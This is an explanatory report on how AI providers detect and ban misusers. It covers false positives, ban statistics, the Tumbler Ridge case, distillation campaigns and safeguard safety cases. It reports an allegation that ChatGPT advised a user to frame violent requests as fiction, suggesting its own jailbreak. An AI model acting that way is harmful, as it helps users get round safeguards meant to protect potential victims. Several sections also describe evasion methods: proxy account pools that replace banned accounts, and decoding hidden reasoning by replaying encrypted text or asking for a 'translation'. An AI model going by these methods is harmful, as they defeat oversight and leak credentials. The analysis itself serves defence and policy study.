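Malicious accounts are rare, so even a detector that seems very accurate can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Reviewers then examine every flag and uphold 95% of the correct ones and 1% of the wrong ones.

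| | Malicious | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Flagged by the detector | 900 | 9,999 |
| Still flagged after review | 855 | about 100 |

The share of the detector's flags that are right is

900 ÷ (900 + 9,999) ≈ 8%

If the provider banned every flagged account, it would ban about eleven innocent customers for each malicious one. After the review, about 90% of the remaining flags are correct, but the provider has still missed 145 malicious accounts and will ban about 100 innocent customers.

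Reviewing the flags would also take about 1,800 hours at ten minutes each, roughly a year's work for one person. Catching more of the malicious accounts would do little to reduce this work. Even if the detector caught 99% of them, only 9% of its flags would be right. Reducing the share of legitimate accounts it flags to 0.01% would help far more, making 47% of its flags right.

A provider can reduce wrong flags by requiring two signals. If two detectors were each as good as the earlier one and made their mistakes independently, only about 10 innocent accounts would trigger both, along with 810 malicious ones. In practice their mistakes overlap. For example, a computer security lecturer might trigger both a malware classifier and a break-in classifier every week of term.

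A real provider also can't fill in the table. It can check a sample of its flags to see how many are wrong, but it doesn't know how many malicious accounts it has missed.

### What Anthropic's ban figures count

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans in each half-year (Anthropic, February 2025; August 2025; January 2026; July 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
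|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

These figures include more than attackers, because Anthropic also bans people for breaching its consumer or commercial terms and for using Claude from a country it doesn't serve. The two 2025 updates mentioned only its Usage Policy, while updates from January 2026 onward also mention the other rules, so the earlier and later figures may not be fully comparable.

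The wording didn't change between the last two updates, so it can't explain why bans rose almost eightfold. Anthropic doesn't break the bans down by reason. 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), a critical report from a Chinese technology outlet, suggests that many of the banned accounts belonged to black-market traders and that location checks led to many more bans. Both seem likely, since resellers can open accounts in bulk and lose them just as quickly.

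Better detection can also raise such figures without any change in behaviour. In August 2025 Anthropic described finding known child abuse images by their hashes. It later added classifiers that can recognise new material. In the first half of 2026, these classifiers produced 2,018 of its 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child exploitation cases.

People can't have examined most of the 11.4 million bans with much care. That total comes to about 63,000 a day, and at ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 1,300 people working eight hours every day. Most of the decisions were presumably automatic, which is reasonable for a batch of fake accounts opened within the same minute, but riskier for a customer who has paid for a year.

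The 42,000 reversals are closer to a minimum than a full count of Anthropic's mistaken bans, because only about 3.5% of bans in early 2026 led to an appeal. Some innocent people will have given up or moved to another model, and Anthropic may have wrongly rejected some appeals. Applying the 11% reversal rate to every ban would give 1.2 million mistakes, but this is probably too high, because people who appeal are probably more likely to be innocent than people who don't. A better estimate would require someone outside the company to review a random sample of all bans, appealed or not.

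OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for government data requests and for reports to NCMEC (126,597 in the first half of 2026), but no total for bans.

Bans can also cost a provider money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports an estimate from Anthropic's IPO filing that customers who broke its rules accounted for 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. This gives Anthropic a financial reason to be lenient with them. It warned investors that tighter restrictions could slow its growth, which at least suggests that it expects to act against violators.

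### Complaints from banned users and the EU's rules

新智元 collected complaints from Claude users in October 2026. One developer said that Anthropic disabled his paid account on 3 October without warning. He said it rejected his appeal, citing its usage policy without naming a clause, and then told him the decision was final. Another developer said that a whole team lost access on a Monday morning, including to two weeks of work stored in its projects. Another user said they were banned 15 minutes after signing up, before sending any messages.

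新智元 did not check these stories against Anthropic's records, and some of the users may have broken a rule without mentioning it. The ban after 15 minutes could have been correct if the sign-up came from an unsupported country. But the complaint about missing reasons is hard to dismiss, because people can't show that they followed a rule if they don't know which one they are accused of breaking.

gck1's *Petition Calls for Anthropic to Implement Fair Account Ban Appeals Process* describes a petition for manual review of bans. No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost access to AI services, wants every appeal to get a real review and a real reason. It also complains that a public post can sometimes make a company look again at a ban after a private appeal has failed, which favours users with a large following.

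If Anthropic gave detailed reasons for bans, attackers would also learn how they were caught. Anthropic could still name the broken rule without revealing how it detected the violation. For example, the message "You signed up from an unsupported country" would help an honest user far more than a reseller, who already knows this.

Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores content for users must give specific reasons when it suspends an account over that content, including the rule it relied on and whether it used automated means. Article 20 requires online platforms to let users complain for free for at least six months after a decision, and forbids platforms to decide those complaints by automated means alone. Under Article 21, users can take the dispute to a certified outside body, although its decision isn't binding.

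These rights may not help most banned Claude users. Article 20 covers services that spread users' content to the public, and a private conversation with an assistant doesn't obviously qualify. Anthropic states that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the Act, and reports on complaint handling only for those. A developer in Berlin who lost access over a private coding session might therefore have to rely on the contract or on data protection law, which limits fully automated decisions that seriously affect people.

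### Where the monitoring has gaps

A provider sees less of a customer's activity when the customer reaches its model through another company. For example, businesses can use Claude through an Amazon cloud account, and Anthropic may never see their prompts. Anthropic says it runs hash matching on its "first-party" services, meaning those it operates itself. A ban from those services wouldn't necessarily close the customer's Amazon account unless the companies shared information.

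Some business customers, including approved customers of Microsoft's Azure service, arrange for the provider not to store their prompts. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but investigators who become suspicious later can't read the conversation. These agreements also protect hospitals' patient records, so abolishing them to expose a few dishonest customers would harm many others.

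Providers can also fail to turn monitoring on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors work with its models, from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms. Privacy doesn't explain this gap. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, but this was a poor substitute for the classifiers because it couldn't reveal what anyone later typed.

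Providers that monitor accounts also find mainly what they have decided to look for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators were at one time searching for fraud, foreign propaganda and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. As a result, the company didn't see how common disturbing conversations had become.

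OpenAI limits reviewers' access to user information and requires them to work within secure systems. People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a colleague, so these limits are necessary, but they also make cases harder to understand. There may also be too few reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group had to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and couldn't keep up.

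### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Eight months before an 18-year-old attacked a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI banned her ChatGPT account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, after killing her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, she killed five children and an educational assistant at the school, and then herself. Around two dozen other people were injured, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026).

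OpenAI gave its version in O'Leary (2026), a letter from its vice president of global policy to the Canadian government. An automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether it had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to report it. OpenAI banned the account but decided it had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" it required for a referral.

OpenAI also had a system for recognising banned users who came back, but it did not catch the attacker's second account. OpenAI discovered that account after her name became public and gave it to the police. For eight months, the ban had not kept her off ChatGPT or led anyone to check on her.

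OpenAI and the plaintiffs suing it dispute who decided against contacting the police. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the law firm that represents victims' families, cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the account, that some wanted to contact the police, and that the company's leaders decided against it. Thirty lawsuits filed on 2 September 2026 allege that the team responsible for public relations, under Chris Lehane, overruled the safety investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that this was "absolutely false" and that the investigators report to him.

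The claim about Lehane is weaker than the claim that staff disagreed. One complaint makes the Lehane claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something the plaintiff believes but can't yet prove. The disagreement seems believable because the account was at least close enough to OpenAI's reporting threshold that the company later said it would report the same account under its newer rules.

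British Columbia also sued OpenAI in California in September, and its attorney general said the company had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). On 3 December, a federal judge ruled that most of the exchanges could become public, but not the specific guidance on weapons and explosives.

EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) describes what each side says the attacker's ChatGPT conversations contain. An amended complaint of 8 December alleges that ChatGPT advised the attacker to present violent requests as fiction, which would mean the model suggested its own jailbreak. It also alleges that the last message came on the day of the shooting, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing". OpenAI replies that the model declined more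 than 1,800 prompts and urged the attacker to seek professional help in more than 500 messages. It adds that more than 10,000 messages didn't mention the school or any of the plaintiffs. The court has not ruled on OpenAI's liability and will hear the company's request to dismiss the case on 11 February 2027.

OpenAI's figure of 1,800 refusals helps its defence of the model, because a model that refuses this often is following its training most of the time. But the figure weakens OpenAI's defence of its monitoring, since account-level monitoring should notice a user who receives hundreds of refusals. If many of the refusals came from the second account, OpenAI had a strong signal there even without knowing that it had banned the same person before.

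OpenAI could have caught the returning user's second account without loosening its strict rule on police referrals, and this would have given reviewers another chance to consider the risk. It has since promised to improve its detection of repeat violators and to review the thresholds its automated systems use.

O'Leary also writes that OpenAI had started refining its referral criteria with outside experts "several months" before her letter, so perhaps before the shooting. If the looser criteria were in force by then, OpenAI could have used them to re-examine accounts it had recently banned for violence, including the attacker's first account. That would have taken much less work than searching every account.

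### OpenAI's police referrals since the shooting

OpenAI was already making referrals to the police in 2025, when Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police* covered them. The main worry then was that the company was reading too much of what users wrote. After Tumbler Ridge, critics blamed it for not reporting enough to the police. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the community in April 2026, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

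OpenAI still requires an imminent and credible risk of harm to others before it reports a user to the police. But it now accepts that this risk can exist even if the user never mentions a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised Canada a direct contact with the country's police, so that reports would go straight to the right office.

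A looser rule for referrals will catch more dangerous people, but it will also send the police to more harmless ones. Suppose reviewers see 1,000 people a year who write about violence in alarming detail, and 10 of them would attack someone. Reporting all 1,000 would mean reporting 990 people who were writing fiction, venting or seriously ill. A mistaken referral can bring armed officers to the home of a person in a mental health crisis, which is worse than losing a subscription to a mistaken ban. OpenAI therefore has good reason to set a higher bar for referrals than for bans, though its bar for referrals in June 2025 seems to have been too high.

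OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company has hundreds of millions of users, so this is at most about one referral per million. Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many referrals led to an arrest. Without this information, it's impossible to tell how much the new criteria changed or how often they were right.

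OpenAI says the referrals are disrupting violent plots, and it linked to two news reports as support. One concerned a farmer in Brazil whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and is now free, but he must wear an electronic tag and may not approach his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's side of the conversation.

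Police in Florida had the same one-sided record in another case. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) describes a 25-year-old man who told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and local police arrested him in May. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation. This case is better evidence for referrals than the Brazilian one because the former girlfriend had kept screenshots of his threats and harassment, so police could check what he had told ChatGPT against what he had done.

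Leaving out the model's replies doesn't obviously protect anyone's privacy, and it may hide whether ChatGPT discouraged the user, encouraged him or treated the conversation as a story. A court would need to know this to judge what he meant.

A potential victim may also know about the danger before the provider does. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI over her former partner, who she said was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation, but her lawyer said it had refused to act for months. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give the man's chat logs to her lawyers. An emergency contact for people in her position might have settled the matter without a lawsuit.

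OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT end a conversation with someone who keeps fixating on hurting another person. This is milder than a ban and leaves the account open, so reviewers can still see what the person does next. The company will also publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. According to Rijo, it hasn't committed to including the number of bans or a breakdown of referrals by country. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, complained to Bond that the only people who can examine such systems are "the same people who make money from it". Marple wants an independent authority that can require companies to report violent threats, so that companies would no longer decide the hardest cases alone.

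## Distillation campaigns spread over thousands of accounts

OpenAI failed to recognise one banned user's second account. A company that wants to copy a model may use thousands of accounts at once, many of which do nothing a reviewer would find suspicious.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" model to imitate the answers. This costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. The technique is common. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, notes that Black Forest Labs distilled its own premium image generator into smaller models, and that OpenAI offers distillation tools to business customers. The dispute is over distilling another company's model without permission. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group,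 distinguishes this from authorised distillation.

### Anthropic's figures from February and September 2026

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), three Chinese AI companies generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

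The companies mainly wanted Claude's skills in coding, reasoning and using tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and asked it to write out the reasoning behind a finished response, which gave DeepSeek worked solutions to train on. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic found its campaign. After Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

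In September Anthropic described further campaigns by seven Chinese labs. Alibaba ran the largest, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July, and used them to train its Qwen models. Moonshot had over 23 million in the same months. DeepSeek had over 12.1 million in 14 days of July, about 80 times the total Anthropic reported for it in February. Anthropic may have become better at finding such traffic, but bans and publicity had not ended it.

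### Why each account can look ordinary

The February figures give an average of

16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 670 exchanges per account

Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted. If they lasted three months, the average would be about seven exchanges a day per account, which many office workers exceed. Usage per account also varied widely. Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts, so it must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges on each.

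A daily rate can be calculated for some later campaigns. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) gives the figures for a campaign against OpenAI on 24 and 25 July. The figures for the other campaigns come from Anthropic's September account.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba at its peak | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | about 860 |
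| Zhipu, extracting reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarding requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | about 6 |
| Campaign against OpenAI | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 2 |

A programmer's coding agent might send 860 requests a day, though nobody would type that many by hand. A per-account limit strict enough to stop Alibaba would therefore inconvenience some honest customers, and it would still miss the campaign against OpenAI.

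Moonshot's forwarded requests were even harder to recognise. Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, displayed Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. A reviewer at Anthropic who read one of these conversations would have seen a real person asking for help with real work.

### How shared details reveal a group

To find such a campaign, a provider has to look for what the accounts have in common. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, followed identical patterns and were active at coordinated times. Anthropic thought this was load balancing, in which a program divides the work among the accounts so that it runs faster and no account attracts attention. Network addresses can also link accounts, for example when customers who claim to live in different countries connect through the same few servers.

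Anthropic says it used metadata, the technical details that accompany a request, to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and match Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It doesn't say what the metadata contained.

The prompts also link the accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt instructing Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. Any business might send this once, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill, look more like an effort to produce training data.

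Suppose 600 accounts each send seven requests a day. Forty of them share a payment card and connect through servers that another 200 also use. Those 200 send the same style of prompt as the remaining 360. No single signal covers the whole group, but together they connect all 600 accounts, which send 4,200 similar requests a day.

Linking accounts by shared details can also connect innocent people. A university might pay for 600 students' accounts with one card and put them on one network, and a lecturer might give them all the same prompt at the same time. Shared details show that accounts belong together, but the provider still has to find out what the group is doing. It could check whether the requests continue all night, or ask the university. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups because fraudsters most often posed as these, so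 genuine students and start-ups also face stricter checks.

Anthropic says it is highly confident in its attributions and that industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms. TechInformed reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee in February about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride", and that Google had disrupted a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini model. Together, these reports make it likely that the campaigns were real, although outsiders can't check which company ran each account.

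### Proxy networks that replace banned accounts

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The labs therefore mostly use proxy services, which resell access through accounts they opened under false identities, often with stolen cards or customers' stolen keys. A lab sends its requests to the proxy, which forwards each one through an account on Anthropic's service or another company's cloud. If Anthropic bans that account, the proxy switches to another.

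One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests. If Anthropic had banned 1,000 of those accounts, the rest could have carried the same traffic by sending about 5% more each. Just Security reports that replacements for banned accounts appeared within hours.

Alibaba first used a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections that appeared to come from people's homes. When Anthropic banned these accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool it had in reserve. Some accounts in the second pool had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so banning them could disrupt several labs at once.

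OpenAI faces the same problem and has banned thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation this year, according to a summary on the Chinese site DoNews. The bans may well slow the campaigns, but the supply of accounts evidently hasn't run out, and a ban can't recover the answers a lab has already collected.

Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a proxy's accounts so that it can act against them all together. It may also require proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale. These measures may not stop a lab that buys its data second-hand. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so it needed no accounts of its own to get them. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently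 to collect customers' conversations. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the United States can stop this trade.

Making a model less useful to copy has had some success. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, but gave up because the model's cybersecurity safeguards spoiled so many of the company's attempts. Its staff then continued the campaign with Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker safeguards.

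### The flaw that exposed hidden reasoning

The July campaign against OpenAI targeted the model's hidden reasoning. Many models reason through a task in writing before they answer, and competitors can learn more from this reasoning than from the answer alone. Providers therefore hide it or show only a summary. To avoid storing the full text, they encrypt it and send it to the customer's software, which returns it with the next message so that the model can continue where it left off.

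The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to write it out in plain text. Johnson reports that OpenAI first saw the activity on 1 July and had linked 15,000 users to it by 28 July, when it stopped the campaign. OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its sign-up controls, expanded its network monitoring and fixed the bug that had let the encrypted text work in a second conversation.

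OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* emphasises that the operators didn't break its encryption, compromise a database or gain direct access to stored conversations. That is true, but OpenAI's own service had decrypted the text for them, with the model again acting as a confused deputy. The service gave customers encrypted text to hold and revealed its contents to whoever sent it back.

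Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, found this flaw at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using only ordinary access to their services. Encrypted reasoning often worked for other users and with other models from the same provider, so someone could use a weaker, less protected model to reveal a stronger model's hidden reasoning. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek used such a method against Claude.

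The flaw also affected customers who had nothing to do with distillation. Programmers often publish records of their work with an AI model, which can include encrypted reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 pieces of reasoning from public collections and recovered 182 credentials and 367 items of personal information. Some of the personal information had never appeared in the user's messages, because the model took it from its memory of earlier conversations. A programmer could remove every visible password from a record and still publish one in the part they couldn't read. Programmers need the provider to repair the flaw, because banning distillers would not protect them, and they should also replace any exposed keys.

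The repair also has to cover every route to the model. In September, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reported that the extraction still worked on one OpenAI model and one Anthropic model through Microsoft's Azure cloud. In more than 99% of cases, the length of the recovered text was within 1% of the provider's own count, so the text was probably close to the original. The researchers had told all three companies before submitting their work.

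OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, describes how the company combines model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract the reasoning behind earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

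This is a large improvement, but attackers can drop methods that fail. Anthropic describes a lab that tried over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then based a larger campaign on the few that worked. Until the provider noticed, such a campaign could have a much higher success rate than the provider measured in its tests.

### The US advisory and its cost to honest customers

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published advisory AA26-251A on distillation. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) lists the six companies the agencies accuse: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies say the campaigns began in late 2024 and name the models each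 company targeted.

CyberScoop quotes the agencies' claim that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The number of exchanges shows that the companies valued the data, but it doesn't show how good their models would have been without it.

According to MeriTalk's summary, the agencies recommend that AI companies improve their detection of unusual prompts, accounts and networks, and subtly alter their answers when they suspect malicious distillation. The agencies also recommend that companies share more intelligence with other model providers, cloud platforms and API aggregators, which give customers access to many companies' models through one service.

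The providers were already working on detection. Sharing more information could help considerably, since a proxy network can spread its traffic so that each company sees only part of it. But sharing also makes mistakes more serious. If one provider wrongly labels the university's accounts as a distillation network and tells the others, the students could lose access to every major model in the same week. Shared warnings should therefore include evidence that other companies can check, and there should be a way to withdraw them.

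Altering answers has a clear advantage over a ban because a banned operator knows to switch accounts, while one who receives slightly worse answers may keep collecting them and train a worse model. But honest customers flagged by mistake wouldn't notice the change either, and a detector can easily flag more honest customers than malicious ones. A customer banned by mistake would at least know and could appeal, whereas a pharmacist who received altered answers when checking a dose might trust a wrong number.

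Altered answers would also reach people with no account at the provider. Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed Claude's answers on to their own customers, who would have received the degraded versions and blamed Kimi or DeepSeek. A provider that alters answers should therefore keep the facts and conclusions correct and change only what is useful for training, such as the detail of the reasoning. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) explores this kind of approach.

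Anthropic has adopted the milder measure of summarising the reasoning, which doesn't require the provider to guess which customers are dishonest. In an OpenAI experiment that O'Shei describes, student models trained on exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security work than those trained on summaries. But *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) shows that a separate model can reconstruct detailed reasoning from answers and summaries, and that training on these reconstructions substantially improves a student model.

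Hiding a model's reasoning also affects honest customers. O’Shei, a software developer, complains that users pay for reasoning they can't see. He wants to see it so he can stop an agent that is going wrong before it does something destructive. A summary may be enough for a letting agency that wants to know why its assistant moved an appointment, but it could omit the first sign that an agent has begun to ignore its instructions. The provider can still monitor the full reasoning, but it knows less than the customer about what the agent is supposed to do.

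The repairs to the hidden-reasoning flaw have a smaller downside. OpenAI's service now discards the later reasoning if a customer edits an earlier message, and Anthropic stops new API accounts from changing what came before Claude's reasoning. Developers who edit conversations for ordinary reasons, such as shortening them, will have to work around these limits. That seems justified, because the leak exposed customers' passwords. In testimony to the US Senate in April, Toner (2026) describes the general problem as a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use.

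### Breach of terms, fraud or attack

Moonshot did not respond to the accusation about OpenAI, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). OpenAI attributes only a "core cluster" of that activity to people working for Moonshot and doesn't know whether the rest is connected. OpenAI published no evidence for the attribution and told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons. Readers have less reason to trust this attribution than Anthropic's, because Anthropic at least describes the kinds of evidence it used.

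The Chinese embassy called an earlier White House accusation of industrial-scale distillation "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation during talks in July as a standard technique.

Distillation is a legitimate technique. Anthropic also calls it legitimate and says AI labs routinely use it on their own models. If a paying customer breaches the provider's terms by training a model on the answers, that is normally a contract dispute. But the provider may have trouble enforcing the contract because the customer named on the account may not exist.

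The contract argument doesn't cover how the labs got access. Using a stolen card or key is wrong whatever the user does with the answers, and opening thousands of accounts under false names to avoid a regional ban is more than a disagreement about terms. The officials' defence is strongest when a lab distils a model through an account it opened honestly, which is not what Anthropic describes.

American companies also present distillation as a safety problem. Anthropic argues that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It also says its own research found that copying general reasoning can help a model gain dangerous biology or hacking skills, even if the copied conversations barely mention those subjects. This is plausible, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping its rivals. It also cites the campaigns to argue for restricting chip exports to China, a policy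 it already supported.

In most of these exchanges, the model did what it was built to do, but the operators breached the provider's terms, usually through fraud. A lab manipulated the model when it tricked Claude into revealing its hidden reasoning, for example by asking it to "translate" its earlier thoughts. Copying encrypted reasoning between conversations combined manipulation with a software flaw, which was the only bug for engineers to fix. None of this was a platform compromise like Hacktron's, since the operators didn't gain control of any of the provider's machines or staff accounts.

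Some of the people most exposed were customers of the accused companies. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded requests containing surveillance footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, and that DeepSeek had passed on working credentials for a Russian government database. These customers thought they were using a Chinese model, but their data went to an American company. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers.

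## Measuring how much bans slow a determined misuser

A useful measure of a ban's effect is how much extra time and money the banned person needs to get the same help, and whether that makes them give up. The number of accounts a provider bans doesn't show this, since distillers' proxy networks, for example, can replace lost accounts within hours.

### From testers' effort to expected harm

In February 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, published advice on how to check safeguards against misuse. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes five steps for a developer:

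1. State what the safeguards have to prevent, which attackers they cover and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards. System safeguards stop people who have access from getting harmful output, and access safeguards keep attackers off the system, as a ban does. Maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards work, for example by paying testers to attack them, and involve outsiders in producing or checking it.
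4. Plan regular reassessments, because people will discover new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and preferably let outsiders criticise the reasoning.

The last step is difficult without a standard for "good enough". For example, knowing that testers need 30 hours to get past the safeguards doesn't by itself establish whether the model is safe to release. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents one way to decide, a safety case that the institute's staff wrote with outside researchers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition of a safety case from a British defence standard: "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use.

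*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose model, without safeguards, could help a beginner cause large-scale harm. Specialists write a set of requests that such a beginner would need answered. Testers then try to get the answers from the protected model, in any wording and order, and graders score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's). The results give a curve for each tester, showing the requests answered against the time spent getting past the safeguards.

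The developer measures the effect of bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for weaknesses. In the main test, the developer tells testers when they would have been banned, instead of banning them, and adds a time penalty to their score. To set the size of the penalty, another team tries to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts then adjust the penalty for illegal methods that the team can't use.

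The next step is to convert the testers' effort into expected harm per year:

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of people who make a serious attempt each year and *D* is the damage if one succeeds. The chance of success after *t* days of work is *p(t)*, and *f(t)* describes how long people keep trying. Safeguards enter the formula as a delay. If they add 60 days to the work of getting a set of answers, a person reaches the same chance of success 60 days later, and by then many will have given up.

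Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 people a year try to misuse a model, and each success would cause $100 million of damage. Without safeguards, anyone who persists for 40 days has a 10% chance of success, and half of the 20 persist that long. The expected harm is 20 × 0.5 × 0.1 × $100 million, or $100 million a year. Safeguards raise the time needed from 40 days to 100, and only one person in ten persists that long, so the expected harm falls to $20 million a year. If these people would cause $10 million of harm a year without the model, the protected model adds $10 million. A developer whose threshold for added harm is $15 million a year could release it.

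Clymer and colleagues also use illustrative figures. The beginner they model has less than $30,000, and they count an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks. They assume that the developer can respond to a new weakness within a month. In one simulation, someone discovers a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard, but the risk takes three months to pass the threshold, so the developer has time to react. They call the one-month figure arbitrary and the calculation a toy model with "highly uncertain parameters". They give no figure for how long a ban delays a misuser.

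The safety case is still useful because the developer must state how much delay it expects from bans and why that would be enough. But it covers beginners with small budgets, so it would be of little use for assessing a state-sponsored group like GTG-1002. It also requires the developer to keep testing after release. One real example of such testing is Anthropic's programme on the bug-reporting site HackerOne, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. This can find new weaknesses, but it wouldn't by itself show how quickly a banned person can return.

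### What a ban costs in days and dollars

The delay from bans depends on how many bans a misuser gets and how long each new account takes to set up. In a simpler invented example, someone needs answers to *N* harmful requests, and each request has a probability *p* of leading to a ban, so they should expect *N* × *p* bans. With 200 requests and a 5% chance each time, that is 10 bans. If a new account costs $50 and takes two days to set up, replacing the banned accounts would cost $500 and take 20 days. At a 50% chance, they should expect 100 bans, and replacing the accounts would cost $5,000 and take 200 days.

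This assumes that the user gets an answer even to a request that leads to a ban. If the provider also withholds the answer, the user has to ask again, and the expected number of bans becomes

N × p ÷ (1 − p)

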